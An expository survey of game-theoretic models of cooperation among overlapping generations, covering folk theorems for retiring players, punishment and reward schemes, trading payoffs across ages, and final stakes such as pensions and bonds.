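Lancia and Russo describe this private effort as a signal of willingness to cooperate. It reassures the others by showing that the member has less to gain from shirking. It doesn't reveal unusual honesty or diligence, because all members in the model are alike. When cooperation is sustainable, the best choice of private effort raises both the organization's expected output and its members' lifetime payoffs. The more accurately output reflects effort, the less the organization needs to interfere with private activities.

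The examples are German apprenticeships, which teach largely general skills under a prescribed curriculum, and universities, which let professors consult but often require them to disclose it. In 1999, American professors spent an average of 43.7 hours a week on work for their institutions and 3.8 on outside activities. These examples show that organizations permit and monitor private effort, but not that they do so for the reason given in the model. Organizations may have simpler reasons, such as attracting better staff.

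An earlier version of the model, which Lancia and Russo (2016) published as *Cooperation in Organizations through Self-Commitment Actions*, includes a compulsory minimum of effort. The minimum raises expected output but reduces the benefit members get from linking rewards to private activities. Lancia and Russo compare this with Rangel's finding that a guaranteed pension weakens the incentive to invest in later generations.

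The two versions differ on which members need the most encouragement when there are three ages. Low output doesn't reveal who shirked, so the punishment must fall on everyone. The young have a longer future to protect, but they also face more periods in which bad luck could end cooperation before they reach the rewards of old age. In the 2016 version, the young are more tempted to shirk if members are impatient, and the middle-aged are more tempted if members are patient. In the 2018 version, the young are always more tempted, so training requirements should fall with seniority and permission to consult should increase. The advice about age therefore looks less secure than the finding that private activities can help.

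An organization can let members rest because they have performed well, rather than because of their age or length of service. Jacobs, Kolb and Taylor (2021), in *Communities, Co-ops, and Clubs*, consider organizations that observe effort imperfectly and cannot pay their members. Such organizations can expel members who perform badly and give a respite to those who perform well.

### Quitting and expulsion

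In Dickson and Shepsle's model, members cannot leave early. If they could shirk and then join another organization whose members knew nothing about them, losing their place in the first would hardly be a punishment. In the five-period group with c = 3, someone who shirked in a new, identical organization every period would get 3 each time, or 15 in all, while a loyal member gets 8.

*Competing Norms of Cooperation* (Eeckhout, 1999) examines organizations that compete for members. If the alternatives are all equally good, members cannot credibly commit to cooperate. In equilibrium, organizations have different norms, and some organizations are better than others for all their members, so a member of a good one has something to lose. Seniors also do better than newcomers, which gives them a reason to stay if moving would mean starting again as a junior, but competition limits how much they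 can take.

Expulsion would be a more natural punishment than the whole group's collapse. Dickson and Shepsle themselves find the collapse implausible, partly because members might renegotiate and partly because real groups usually punish the offender. A tribe may banish a warrior who avoids his duties, and a party may deny a disloyal legislator a good committee seat.

If expelled members get nothing afterwards, expulsion deters them exactly as much as a collapse would, so the conditions on k stay the same. But the others may not be willing to carry it out. If they expel a young shirker, they lose all the work that person might still have done, so they may prefer to forgive. They lose nothing by expelling someone in the last working period, who was about to stop contributing anyway. The group must also be able to keep former members from enjoying what it produces. A firm can stop paying someone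 it has dismissed, but a village that defends its borders protects everyone who lives inside them.

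## How the folk theorem works when every player retires

Members of Cremer's organization who have stopped working still benefit from what the young produce, so they have something to lose until they leave. The folk theorem for overlapping-generations games extends this idea to almost any stage game. If players are patient, and live and overlap for long enough, they can come close to any feasible payoffs that give each player more than their minmax payoff.

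### A reward that the young can withhold

In the four-period prisoner's dilemma with roles A and B, players could defect in their own last period while their partner still cooperated, and any other defection ended cooperation for good. The same rule works for longer lives. Suppose one player retires every T periods, so each player stays for 2T periods, and nobody discounts the future.

A player who complies earns 2(T − 1) + 0 in the first overlap and 2(T − 1) + 3 in the second. The total is 4T − 1, so the lifetime average is 2 − 1/(2T) per period. That is 1.75 when T = 2, 1.95 when T = 10 and 1.99 when T = 50.

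The table shows what players can still expect if they comply or defect. T is at least 2, and r is the number of periods left in the current overlap, including the present one. In the first two rows, r is also at least 2.

| Who is deciding | Complies | Defects |
|---|---|---|
| Older player, r periods left | 2r + 1 | r + 2 |
| Younger player, r periods left in the overlap | 2r + 2T − 1 | r + T + 2 |
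| Younger player, in the partner's last period | 2T + 1 | T + 1 |

Complying is always better than defecting. The older player is most tempted to defect with two periods left, when complying gives 2 + 3 = 5 and defecting gives 3 + 1 = 4. This margin of 1 stays the same however long the players live.

Because complying is strictly better, the rule still works with some discounting. With very long overlaps, it works if δ is at least about 0.71, compared with 0.5 for permanent players. The younger player is most tempted to defect one period before the partner's last. Defecting then gains 1 immediately, while the benefits of complying begin only after a period in which the younger player gets 0.

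As in the four-period example, cooperation unravels if the younger player also defects in the older player's last period. It still unravels if both players always defect in the older player's last m periods, because in the period before those, the older player gets 2 + m by cooperating and 3 + m by defecting.

The final reward is worth 2 to the retiring player, who gets 3 with it and 1 without it, while defecting gains only 1. In other stage games, defecting may gain more, and the reward then has to last several periods. If a single defection gains 10 and the reward is worth 2 per period, the younger players must keep it up for more than five periods.

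### What Salant, Kandori and Smith proved

Salant, Kandori and Smith showed that final rewards can also sustain cooperation in many games besides the prisoner's dilemma. Each concluded that the usual folk theorem still holds when players retire, if they are patient and overlap for long enough. Morooka (2022), in *A New Folk Theorem in OLG Games*, credits Kandori with the first proof for games with any number of players.

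Kandori's players do not discount the future. They need not arrive at regular intervals, but their lives and the periods between replacements must be long enough. The required lengths depend on how close the players' payoffs must be to the target. The stage game only needs some feasible payoffs that give every player more than their minmax payoff, so it can have a single equilibrium, as the prisoner's dilemma does. Kim and Morooka note that the result also holds when the discount factor δ is slightly below 1, because the punishments leave offenders strictly worse off.

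In Smith's basic model, one player retires every T periods and players discount the future by a factor δ. Smith proved two kinds of theorem, which differ in whether the required δ may depend on T. In the non-uniform version, we first choose a large enough T and then a δ close enough to 1 for that T, so a longer T may require a higher δ. In the uniform version, T and δ each have a fixed minimum, and the theorem holds for any combination above both. If T = 200 and δ = 0.99 are enough in the uniform version, then T = 2,000 and δ = 0.99 are enough too. The non-uniform version doesn't guarantee this.

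| Theorem | Discounting | Length of life and patience | Condition on the players' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandori | None, or very slight | Overlaps must be long enough | None |
| Smith, non-uniform | Yes | T first, then δ high enough for that T | None |
| Smith, uniform | Yes | Any T and δ above fixed minimums | Payoffs must differ enough between players |

The entries in the last column differ because players need a reason to carry out punishments, and the three theorems provide it in different ways.

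### What happens after a deviation

In *The Folk Theorem for Finitely Repeated Games with Mixed Strategies*, Gossner (1995) describes how Kandori, as an intermediate step, considered a game of fixed length after which each player receives an extra payoff that depends on how everyone behaved. Kandori showed that a fixed set of extra payoffs is enough to support cooperation, however long the game lasts. In an overlapping-generations game, the remaining players can provide these payoffs themselves by treating a retiring colleague well or badly.

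Morooka gives a full set of strategies for any number of players. For most of each overlap, players repeat a sequence of actions that yields the target payoffs. Then, for a fixed number of periods, they reward the oldest player by choosing the outcome that player likes best. After that, they play an equilibrium of the stage game until the oldest player leaves. The reward period doesn't get longer as lives get longer, so it has little effect on average payoffs when players are patient and live long.

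If someone deviates early in an overlap, the others hold that player to the minmax payoff for long enough to wipe out the gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gains a player 1, and each period of mutual defection gives the offender 1 less than cooperation would. One period of punishment would cancel the gain exactly, so two are enough to leave the offender worse off. For a while after the punishment, the players choose outcomes that are somewhat worse for the offender than those that would have followed another player's deviation.

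Close to a retirement there isn't enough time for this. If the retiring player deviates then, the others hold that player to the minmax payoff during the periods when they would have provided the reward. If a younger player deviates, everyone plays the stage-game equilibrium until the retiring player has left, so the retiring player loses the reward even though someone else deviated. The younger player is punished at the start of the next overlap.

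The delay is useful because punishing someone can lower the punisher's own payoff. An immediate minmax punishment might require the retiring player to take part, and the others could not reward that player afterward. Players need no such reward for playing a stage-game equilibrium, because each is already playing a best response to the others.

Players who will stay for a long time can be induced to punish others even at a large loss to themselves. Suppose that punishing A for ten periods lowers B's payoff by 2 per period, or 20 in all. If B refuses, B becomes the new offender. After the punishment ends, B will average 1.6 per period if the last offender was A and 1.5 if it was B. Over 300 periods this difference adds up to 30, so B will punish A even if refusing would have saved the whole 20. A small difference in later payoffs is enough if it lasts long enough, provided that A and B can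 be treated differently.

### Why identical interests cause trouble

Suppose three players each press one of two buttons, red or blue. Each gets 1 if all three press the same button and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by pressing different buttons, so the minmax payoff is 0. From the folk theorem, we would expect patient players to be able to sustain an average payoff of, say, 0.1.

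Permanent players cannot average less than 1/4 in equilibrium. Even if they choose at random, at least two of them press the same button with probability 1/2 or more, so the third player can press it too and get at least 1/4. Let v be the lowest average payoff in any equilibrium. A player who deviates this way has an average payoff of at least (1 − δ)/4 + δv, where the first term comes from the current round and the second from later rounds, since no equilibrium gives less than v. In the equilibrium that gives v, deviating cannot be better, so v ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δv, which means that v is at least 1/4.

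The three players always receive identical payoffs, so they cannot reward only those who punish. If two players hold the third to 0, they get 0 themselves. They might accept this in return for higher payoffs later, but the offender would receive the same higher payoffs, which would undo the punishment. Fudenberg and Maskin used a game of this kind to show that their theorem needed an extra condition with three or more players.

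Their condition, full dimensionality, requires the set of feasible payoffs in an n-player game to have n dimensions, so that one player's payoff can change a little without changing anyone else's. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1992), in *Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, showed that a weaker condition is enough, namely that no two players have equivalent utilities. Two players' utilities are equivalent when one player's payoff is an increasing linear function of the other's. Three people who divide a fixed sum violate full dimensionality because any two shares determine the third, but they satisfy the weaker condition because their interests conflict.

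Under this condition, the players can find a separate punishment outcome for each player. Each player likes their own punishment outcome less than the target and less than the other players' punishment outcomes. An offender first receives the minmax payoff for several periods, and then the players move to that offender's punishment outcome. Punishers take part because if one refused, the group would move to that player's punishment outcome instead.

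The folk theorem can fail for permanent players even if only two of them have the same interests. Abreu and colleagues discuss a three-player game in which players 2 and 3 always receive the same payoff. Every player's minmax payoff is 0, and a payoff of 1/4 for everyone is feasible, but no equilibrium with permanent players gives players 2 and 3 less than 1/2.

Retirement makes it possible to reward the punishers without rewarding the offender, because the reward can wait until the offender has left. In the button game, suppose that two players hold an offender to 0, and that after the offender retires, everyone presses the same button for 20 periods. Each punisher then gets 20 over those periods, compared with 2 at the target average of 0.1. A punisher who stopped punishing could gain at most 1 immediately but would become the new offender, and the 20 good periods would begin only after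 that player had retired. The newcomer who replaces the offender also benefits from the good periods, but this does no harm.

Players with identical payoffs at every moment can still have different lifetime payoffs, because they are present at different times. Kandori's folk theorem therefore needs no condition on the payoff set. It does need overlaps long enough for the punishers to collect their reward before they retire.

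Players who discount value a reward less the longer they must wait for it. With a discount factor of δ = 0.99, a reward of 20 that arrives after 100 periods is worth about 7.3 now. After 1,000 periods it is worth less than 0.001. Longer lives can therefore weaken the incentive to punish unless players also become more patient. This is why the non-uniform theorem fixes the length of life first and δ second.

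Smith's uniform theorem has to hold for very long lives at a given δ, so it cannot rely on waiting. Smith assumed full dimensionality instead. Abreu and colleagues replaced this assumption with their condition on equivalent utilities and obtained the target payoffs exactly rather than approximately. They strongly suspected that the uniform theorem needs such a condition, but left the question open.

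### A small threat at the end of a long life

Benoît and Krishna divide a repeated game into ordinary play and an end-game, which helps explain why a reward of fixed size can discipline a player over a life of any length. In their terms, an end-game has a threat of M if it has a good equilibrium and, for each player, a bad equilibrium that gives that player at least M less. Their main theorem shows that an end-game with a large enough threat is sufficient for a folk theorem, and that the M required depends on the stage game but not on how many times it is repeated.

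A loss of M at the end can support cooperation over a thousand periods, even though it is tiny compared with what is at stake in between, because it has to prevent defection only in the last few periods. Once players expect cooperation in those periods, they have that cooperation to lose as well as M, which makes them willing to cooperate a little earlier. In earlier periods, most of the incentive comes from the players' own future cooperation.

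A version of the prisoner's dilemma with degrees of cooperation shows how fast this incentive grows. Each player chooses a level of help x between 0 and 1, which lowers their own payoff by x and raises their partner's by 2x. Both also receive a basic payoff of 1. Levels 0 and 1 give the same payoffs as defection and cooperation in the original game. After the last period, each player receives a bonus of 0.01 if everyone has kept to the plan.

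In the last period, both players are just willing to help at level 0.01, since withholding help saves 0.01 but forfeits the 0.01 bonus. One period earlier, a player who withholds help loses both the bonus and the last period's net gain of 0.01, so both will help at level 0.02. The level doubles with each earlier period, reaching 0.64 in the seventh from the end. In the eighth from the end and all earlier periods, each player has at least 1.28 to lose and helps fully. A bonus of 0.01 therefore supports full cooperation in all but the last seven periods of a game of any length.

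If cooperation is all or nothing, the bonus has to be larger. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 1 by defecting in the last period, so the bonus must exceed 1. It doesn't have to grow with the length of the game, because a bonus of a little over 1 is enough to sustain cooperation worth 200 over a hundred periods, or 2,000 over a thousand.

Benoît and Krishna suggest several ways to create such a threat. Two partners could each put money into a joint account at the start and divide it at the end. If each needs to have 1.5 at stake after 100 periods, and the account grows at the partners' discount rate, a deposit of less than 0.01 each is enough when δ = 0.95. If both have cooperated, they split the account equally, and if one has defected, the other gets everything. Both divisions can be equilibria if the bank pays out only when the partners name the same division, since neither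 gains by naming a different one.

An employer could give a gold watch to employees who retire with a good record. The watch is worth very little compared with a lifetime's wages, but it only has to be worth more than an employee could gain by misbehaving shortly before leaving. Benoît and Krishna offer no evidence that employers give watches for this reason. Conscience could also deter late misbehaviour. If defecting after a long period of cooperation feels as bad as losing slightly more than 1, players will cooperate to the end.

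In an overlapping-generations game, the next generation begins during the current generation's end-game. Benoît and Krishna prove their version of the folk theorem for a timetable in which retirements come in clusters. The members of a generation enter a fixed number of periods apart, spend most of their lives together, and leave in the same order and at the same intervals. If a generation has three members, A, B and C, the group first gives A its best outcome for a while. After A retires, B gets its best outcome, and then C does.

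These rewards cannot all have the same length. B may do badly during A's reward, so B's reward must be long enough to compensate. C has to wait through the rewards of both A and B. Benoît and Krishna therefore choose the length of A's reward first, then B's, and then an interval between retirements long enough to give C what it needs. They make the rest of life so long that these final periods have almost no effect on average payoffs.

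This theorem fixes patience first and then the length of life, so punishers cannot count on a reward after the offender has gone. When players have equivalent utilities, Benoît and Krishna raise the lower limit on payoffs, because someone with the same interests as the offender may refuse to carry out the punishment. In the button game, this limit is 1/4, so their theorem covers average payoffs from 1/4 to 1, while Kandori's covers those from 0 to 1.

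Morooka also fixes δ before choosing the length of life. He finds that players can then exchange benefits between youth and old age, which lets them reach payoffs outside the usual feasible set.

### Punishments that have to be unpredictable

Sometimes a punisher must choose at random. Suppose an offender and a punisher each choose heads or tails, and the offender gets 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. If the punisher's choices are predictable, the offender can match them every time and get 1. If the punisher tosses a coin, the offender gets 1/2 on average. The minmax payoff is 1/2 when the punisher can randomise and 1 when the punisher cannot.

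Gossner notes that Kandori and Smith proved their theorems for pure strategies, in which nobody randomises. The same proofs work if players can randomise and everyone can check the probabilities they used. Usually, though, players see only the resulting action. If a punisher is supposed to toss a coin and plays tails, the others cannot tell whether the coin decided it, so they cannot threaten to punish the punisher for failing to toss it. If the punisher's payoff is 1 lower from heads than from tails, the punisher will be tempted to choose tails too often.

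For permanent players, Fudenberg and Maskin solved the problem by making punishers indifferent between heads and tails. Each time a punisher chooses heads, the punisher's later payoffs rise by just enough to offset the loss of 1, so the punisher is willing to toss the coin. Benoît and Krishna use a public lottery to adapt this to long finite games. The punisher's past choices determine the chance that the lottery selects an outcome the punisher prefers.

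Gossner found a method that doesn't require a public lottery. After a long punishment, the players apply a statistical test to each punisher's choices. In the coin game, they count how often the punisher chose heads and tails in the periods when the offender chose heads, and do the same for the periods when the offender chose tails. A punisher who tossed a coin should have chosen each side about half the time in both sets of periods. The test score is the sum of the differences between the actual and expected counts, divided by the number of periods.

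Suppose the punishment lasts 100 periods and the offender chooses each side 50 times. A punisher who really tosses a coin will typically score about 0.1. A punisher who alternates between heads and tails chooses each side 50 times, so a simple count would not reveal the pattern. But an offender who notices it can match it every time. The punisher then chooses heads in all 50 periods in which the offender chooses heads, instead of the expected 25, and the score is 1.

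If the pass mark is 0.25, a punisher can pass only if the offender matched fewer than 63 times in 100. A longer punishment allows a stricter mark because an honest punisher's score falls towards zero. Gossner proves that, in a long enough punishment, an honest punisher almost always passes, whatever the others do. He also proves that if all the punishers pass, the offender's average payoff cannot be far above the minmax payoff.

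Players who pass receive a reward at the end of the game that is large enough to make them want to keep the risk of failing small. They don't have to toss the coin exactly as prescribed and may find other ways to pass, but any pattern that helps the offender much will show up in the score. Because players no longer need to be indifferent, the method is less delicate than Fudenberg and Maskin's.

In *Overlapping Generation Games with Mixed Strategies* (1996), Gossner proved a folk theorem for players who retire and whose colleagues can see their choices but not the probabilities behind them. His method rewards punishers at the end of their lives, and discounting reduces the value of these rewards, as it does with other delayed rewards. Morooka cannot use this method because in his theorem lives get longer while δ stays fixed. His main result therefore uses only punishments that do not need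 randomisation, but he can add the stronger random punishments if everyone can observe the probabilities.

### How much the theorems settle

A lifespan that is "long enough" can be very long. The proofs show that some sufficient lifespan exists, and they use more periods than necessary to keep the arguments simple. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, four periods are enough for an average payoff of 1.75. With many players, punishments that also hurt the punishers, and a target payoff that is hard to sustain, the players may need hundreds of periods together.

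The number of opportunities to respond matters more than the number of years. Benoît and Krishna consider players who share a single year but can change their actions often. If defecting for the whole year would gain 1, defecting for one of 250 working days gains 0.004 before the others can respond. A modest threat at the end of the year is large compared with that gain. They add that the same reasoning gives a folk theorem for short-lived generations who respond frequently. This works only if the others notice a defection quickly, which is easier when someone misses a shift than when someone builds a bridge badly.

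All these theorems assume that players know everything that has happened in the game, including before they arrived. A newcomer has to know whether a colleague deserves a final reward, and may have to help punish someone for an offence committed under the previous senior member. In the coin game, players would need a complete record of a long sequence of heads and tails. The theorems do not include a way for newcomers to get this information.

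Even when its conditions hold, the folk theorem doesn't predict that players will cooperate. As with permanent players, constant defection is an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, and some equilibria favour one role over another. For example, patient players with long enough lives can come very close to an arrangement in which the player in role A always cooperates and the player in role B defects every fourth round. In every generation, whoever inherits role A then does worse than whoever inherits role B.

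Fudenberg and Maskin hoped that small doubts about players' rationality might help to choose among equilibria. In their theorem for games of fixed length, each outcome depends on a small chance that players are irrational in a particular way, so one could favour the outcomes supported by the most plausible kind of irrationality. Benoît and Krishna showed that this cannot work in general, because a single kind can support all the outcomes. Each player needs only a small chance of becoming indifferent to all outcomes towards the end of the game, which Benoît and Krishna say looks more like senility than irrationality.

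Cooperation is only one of several equilibria, and the theory does not show whether people will reach it. Offerman and colleagues therefore ran an experiment, which can provide some of the missing evidence.

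## How discounting and lifespan change what can be achieved

Permanent players could also reach the payoffs in Kandori's and Smith's theorems. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoffs of two permanent players with the same δ can't add up to more than 4, so if one averages more than 2, the other averages less. But players who retire at different dates can sometimes both average more than 2 if they get their highest payoffs while young and lower ones when old.

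### Trading payoffs between youth and old age

Suppose there are two roles, each player stays for 2T periods, and the young player always defects while the old player always cooperates. Each player gets 3 per period when young and 0 when old. The two players' payoffs total 3 per period, compared with 4 under mutual cooperation, so the plan looks wasteful.

But a player who is just entering gives less weight to old age than to youth. Let D stand for δ to the power T, which is the weight on a payoff one overlap later. A player who gets x per period when young and y when old has a discounted lifetime average of

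(x + Dy)/(1 + D).

With x = 3 and y = 0, this is 3/(1 + D), which is more than 2 when D is below 1/2. If δ = 0.95, overlaps of 14 periods are long enough to bring D below 1/2. In each period the old player loses 2 and the young player gains only 1, but when each player's payoffs are valued from the start of life, the loss is weighted D times as heavily as the gain.

Permanent players with the same discount factor δ can't gain by trading payoffs across time, because they give each period the same weight. Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, showed that permanent players can make such trades if one is more patient than the other. The patient player accepts low payoffs early in return for high ones later. In an overlapping-generations game, players can trade even with the same discount factor, because players of different ages value the same period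 differently.

People do make trades of this kind in the laboratory. In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2024) had subjects with different discount factors play infinitely repeated coordination games. When the factors were far apart, subjects often traded, with the impatient player taking the higher payoffs first. Even a small difference reduced coordination failures, because subjects could use it to decide whose turn should come first. Subjects differed in patience rather than age, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would trade with successors they haven't met.

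The plan also makes B0, the founding member who is already old when the game begins, worse off. B0 gets 0 per period instead of 2 and was never young in the game, when it could have benefited. Kim and Morooka leave the founders out when they calculate payoffs. A pension scheme has the opposite effect, because it gives the founding old a windfall.

Growth in payoffs can reverse the direction of the trade between young and old. If all payoffs grow by a factor G from one overlap to the next, old age has a weight of DG instead of D. Once DG is above 2, players in the prisoner's dilemma do better if the young cooperate and the old defect. *Overlapping generations games with growing payoffs* (2021) deals with trade over time and pension schemes in a growing economy.

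### Why only D matters

A pair of lifetime averages is feasible if some plan produces it, whether or not the players would want to follow that plan. Kim and Morooka describe all the feasible averages for plans that every generation repeats. They show that it is enough to look at plans in which each player repeats one action throughout each overlap, and at lotteries over such plans. The prisoner's dilemma has four combinations of actions, and the pattern repeats after two overlaps, so there are 16 such plans regardless of how long each overlap lasts.

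The proof uses the fact that nobody retires during an overlap. Suppose δ = 0.9, an overlap lasts two periods, and the plan is to cooperate in the first and defect in the second. The first period has 1/1.9, or about 53 per cent, of the overlap's weight for both players, whatever their ages. The players could instead hold a lottery at the start of the overlap, cooperating in both periods with 53 per cent probability and otherwise defecting in both. Each player's expected payoff would not change. If the players do this in every overlap, they turn any plan into a lottery over constant ones.

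In a constant plan, δ and T affect the averages only through D, so the whole feasible set also depends on them only through D. For example, players with δ = 0.9 and overlaps of two periods can reach exactly the same averages as players with δ = 0.81 and overlaps of one.

Kim and Morooka also prove that the feasible set shrinks as D rises, that is, as players become more patient. To see why with two roles, give each role's payoff a weight and find the plan with the highest weighted total. Let w₁ be the part that players receive when young and w₂ the part they receive when old, so that the plan is worth (w₁ + Dw₂)/(1 + D). If w₂ were larger than w₁, the players could swap what they do in odd and even overlaps. They would then receive w₂ when young and w₁ when old, which would raise the total. So w₁ is at least as large as w₂ in the best plan. If D falls, this plan is worth at least as much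 as before, and some other plan may be worth more. The argument works for any weights, including negative ones, so the set expands in every direction as D falls.

As D approaches 1, the feasible set becomes the ordinary one for permanent players. As D approaches 0, it becomes a box, where each role can get anything between its lowest and highest stage-game payoffs, whatever the others get. For the prisoner's dilemma, the box is a square with each payoff running from 0 to 3.

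The change is most striking in the button game, where all three players get 1 or all get 0. Permanent players with the same δ always have equal average payoffs in this game. Retiring players can have unequal averages, even though their interests are identical at every moment. If D = 1/2 and they coordinate only during the overlaps in which the holder of role 1 is the youngest, the holders of role 1 average 4/7, those of role 2 average 1/7, and those of role 3 average 2/7.

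Both results also hold when overlaps have unequal lengths. To prove that the feasible set still shrinks as D rises, Kim and Morooka add imaginary players who have only one action and always get 0. But the set need not shrink if different generations can follow different plans. Suppose each player lives for two periods, and in each period either role A gets 1 and role B gets 0, or the reverse. If A1 gets 1 in both periods, B1 can get 1 only when old. B1's average is then at most 0.47 when δ = 0.9 and 0.33 when δ = 0.5, so in this example being less patient lowers the most B1 can get.

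### What the old will accept

The plan in which the young always defect is feasible, but it isn't an equilibrium. An old player who follows it gets 0 in every remaining period but could get at least 1 per period by defecting. No threat can deter this, because punishment can't push a player's payoff below the minmax of 1. A final reward would help only if it raised the old player's average payoff over old age to at least 1.

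The young player can still average more than 2. If the young player defects on a cooperating partner in half the periods and both cooperate in the rest, the young player averages about 2.5 and the old player about 1. The table shows the highest lifetime average that both roles can reach, first if the old player would accept any payoff and then if the old player must average at least 1.

| D | Old accept anything | Old average at least 1 |
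|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 2.40 | 2.20 |
| 0.1 | 2.73 | 2.36 |
| 0.01 | 2.97 | 2.49 |
| Close to 0 | 3.00 | 2.50 |

Morooka proved that in the prisoner's dilemma, players with long enough lives can approximate any pair of averages between 1 and 2.5, including 2.5 each, in a subgame perfect equilibrium. One role's average doesn't limit the other's. He fixes δ first, at any value close enough to 1, and then makes lives so long that D is nearly 0. In other games, the upper limit for a role is the most it can get in the stage game while everyone else gets at least their minmax payoff. Morooka had earlier proved a two-player version in *Equilibrium payoffs in two-player discounted OLG games* (2021), assuming that players could use public lotteries and observe the probabilities behind each other's choices. The later theorem needs neither assumption and covers any number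 of players.

For example, in one equilibrium for the prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.95, each overlap consists of several five-period cycles followed by one extra period.

| Part of the overlap | Young player | Old player |
|---|---|---|
| First two periods of each cycle | Defects, gets 3 | Cooperates, gets 0 |
| Last three periods of each cycle | Cooperates, gets 2 | Cooperates, gets 2 |
| Final period before retirement | Cooperates, gets 0 | Defects, gets 3 |

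If anyone departs from the plan, everybody defects from then on. The old accept their two bad periods in each cycle because the next three more than make up for them and the final reward is still to come. The young player is most tempted to defect in the last period of mutual cooperation before the partner's reward. With overlaps of 51 periods, compared with immediate and permanent mutual defection, following the plan at that point yields about 2.5 more, while defecting on a cooperating partner yields 2 more.

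The lifetime average is 1.90 with overlaps of 11 periods, 2.07 with 21, 2.33 with 51 and 2.42 with 101. Players with short lives would therefore do better to cooperate steadily. Players with long lives could get closer to 2.5 if the young defected slightly more often. But the old would then have less reason to comply, and δ might have to be higher.

Morooka's general equilibrium works in the same way. The sequence played for most of each overlap gives the youngest player the target payoff and everyone else a lower payoff that is still above the minmax level. After the oldest player receives a final reward and retires, the sequence changes to favour the newcomer. Players receive most of their discounted payoff before they grow old, so their lifetime average is close to the target.

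No equilibrium that repeats from one generation to the next can give more than 2.5, however patient the players are and however long they live. To see why, let x be the amount by which a young player's average exceeds 1, and y the corresponding amount for an old player. x can be negative, but y must be at least 0 because an old player can always defect. A newcomer can defect for life, so x + Dy must also be at least 0.

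Now consider what happens in role B during A1's life. An old player holds the role at first, and then a young one does. Valued from A1's entry, the amount by which their payoffs exceed 1 is proportional to

y + Dx = (1 − D²)y + D(x + Dy),

which is at least 0. Over A1's lifetime, then, the players in role B together average at least 1. We have now weighted both roles' payoffs in the same way, so the two averages must be possible in the stage game. If B averages at least 1 there, A can average at most 2.5. Morooka's proof for more players uses the same idea.

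### Lives that are short or long relative to patience

The order in which a theorem fixes patience and lifespan matters because it determines what D approaches. Kandori's players don't discount, so D is 1. Smith's non-uniform theorem fixes T and then lets δ approach 1, so D also approaches 1 and players gain nothing from trading payoffs. Morooka fixes δ and then lengthens lives, so D approaches 0 and players gain as much as possible from trading payoffs. Smith's uniform theorem covers both cases, but only for payoffs in the ordinary feasible set.

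If two people each serve on a committee for four years, with one of them leaving every two years, and they discount the future by 3 per cent a year, D is 0.94. For D to fall below 1/2, they would have to stay for 46 years, or for 14 years if they discounted the future by 10 per cent a year. Steady cooperation is therefore the better plan in this prisoner's dilemma for many human organizations. Trading is more attractive in games where it wastes less. If an old player could pass payoffs to a young one without loss, later generations would gain whenever D was below 1.

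Meeting more often makes defection easier to deter but doesn't change D. If people switch from meeting once a year to once a month, δ moves closer to 1 and T becomes twelve times larger, and the two effects on D cancel. Morooka's theorem therefore fits people who respond to one another quickly and who, when they join, care very little about the later part of their stay.

### What remains unsolved

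Kim and Morooka's feasible set bounds players' payoffs for a given δ and T, but it doesn't show how much of the set they can reach in equilibrium. More patience makes players easier to discipline but reduces their gains from trade, so an intermediate δ may be best.

Kim and Morooka give an example in which each player lives for two periods and has discount factor δ. The players can choose an outcome that gives the young player 2 and the old player 1, for a lifetime average of (2 + δ)/(1 + δ). A young player can get 3 by deviating, but both players then get −1 in the next period. The young player will therefore follow the plan only if 2 + δ ≥ 3 − δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. Above that threshold, more patience lowers the average, from 1.67 at δ = 1/2 to 1.53 at δ = 0.9, because it puts more weight on the lower payoff in old age. By contrast, permanent players who can use a public lottery never lose equilibrium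 payoffs by becoming more patient.

Kim and Morooka (*Journal of Mathematical Economics*, 2025) left the equilibrium payoffs for given δ and T to future research. The recursive method economists use for permanent players works because the game ahead looks the same in every period. With overlapping generations, the game ahead changes as the players age. Morooka wrote in 2022 that recursive methods were no longer available for such games, but Kim and Morooka think a recursive description would be fairly straightforward to write down. It would have to track payoffs at every point in a player's life, however, and with two roles and overlaps of 51 periods there are 102 such points.

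## Giving departing members a stake in what follows

Final rewards within the stage game require younger players to accept a poor payoff so that a departing colleague can have a good one. A group can also reward departing members from outside the game, such as with money they collect on retirement or an asset they can sell. Like any final reward, this works if defectors lose it and it is worth more than a member could gain by defecting at the end.

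### Bonds, pensions and gold watches

Members can fund this stake themselves, as with the joint account that Benoît and Krishna propose. In their example, a lone defector gets 5 instead of 2, and each partner's deposit grows to 4 by the end. A partner who defects in the last round therefore gains 3 but loses the deposit of 4, because the other partner takes all 8 in the account.

Neither partner has to trust the other to pay, because the bank holds the money until they agree on a division. But a defector who is due nothing loses nothing by refusing to agree, and so could hold out for a share. If the other partner conceded 1 of the 8 to settle, the defector would get 3 + 1 = 4, the same as from cooperating. The deposits therefore have to exceed the gain from defecting by more than the innocent partner might concede.

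An employer provides a pension or a retirement gift, such as a gold watch, after the employee has done the work, so it could save money by withholding the reward. A contract may prevent this. Even without one, the remaining employees can see how the firm treats people who retire, and those hoping for the same reward could stop behaving well if the firm withholds it from someone else. This reason to pay disappears if the firm is about to close.

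The stake must be larger if the employer doesn't detect every offence. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) considers how a government could set wages over two periods to deter corruption. If a bribe is worth b and the government detects it with probability p, an official must stand to lose at least b/p. Deterring a bribe of 10,000 with a one-in-five chance of detection therefore requires a later payment of at least 50,000. The government can recover the cost by charging recruits an entrance fee, which serves as a bond that honest officials get back. Many recruits couldn't afford such a fee, though they might accept lower wages at first instead.

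A pension also deters less if employees doubt that they will receive it. In *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct*, Johnsen and Marcus (2020) apply efficiency wage theory to state and local police in the United States. Under this theory, well-paid workers behave well because they have more to lose. Johnsen and Marcus also warn that state and municipal pension systems are badly underfunded. If the official in the example saw only an 80 per cent chance of payment, the promised amount would have to rise from 50,000 to 62,500.

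### Selling a good name

A retiring business owner can get a final payment from whoever takes over. Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, studies a business whose name outlasts its owners. A customer decides whether to trust the current owner. If the customer does not, both get 0. If the customer does, honest service gives each of them 1, while cheating gives the owner 2 and the customer −1. Each owner stays for only one period, so with no stake in what happens after they leave, every owner would cheat and no customer would trust them.

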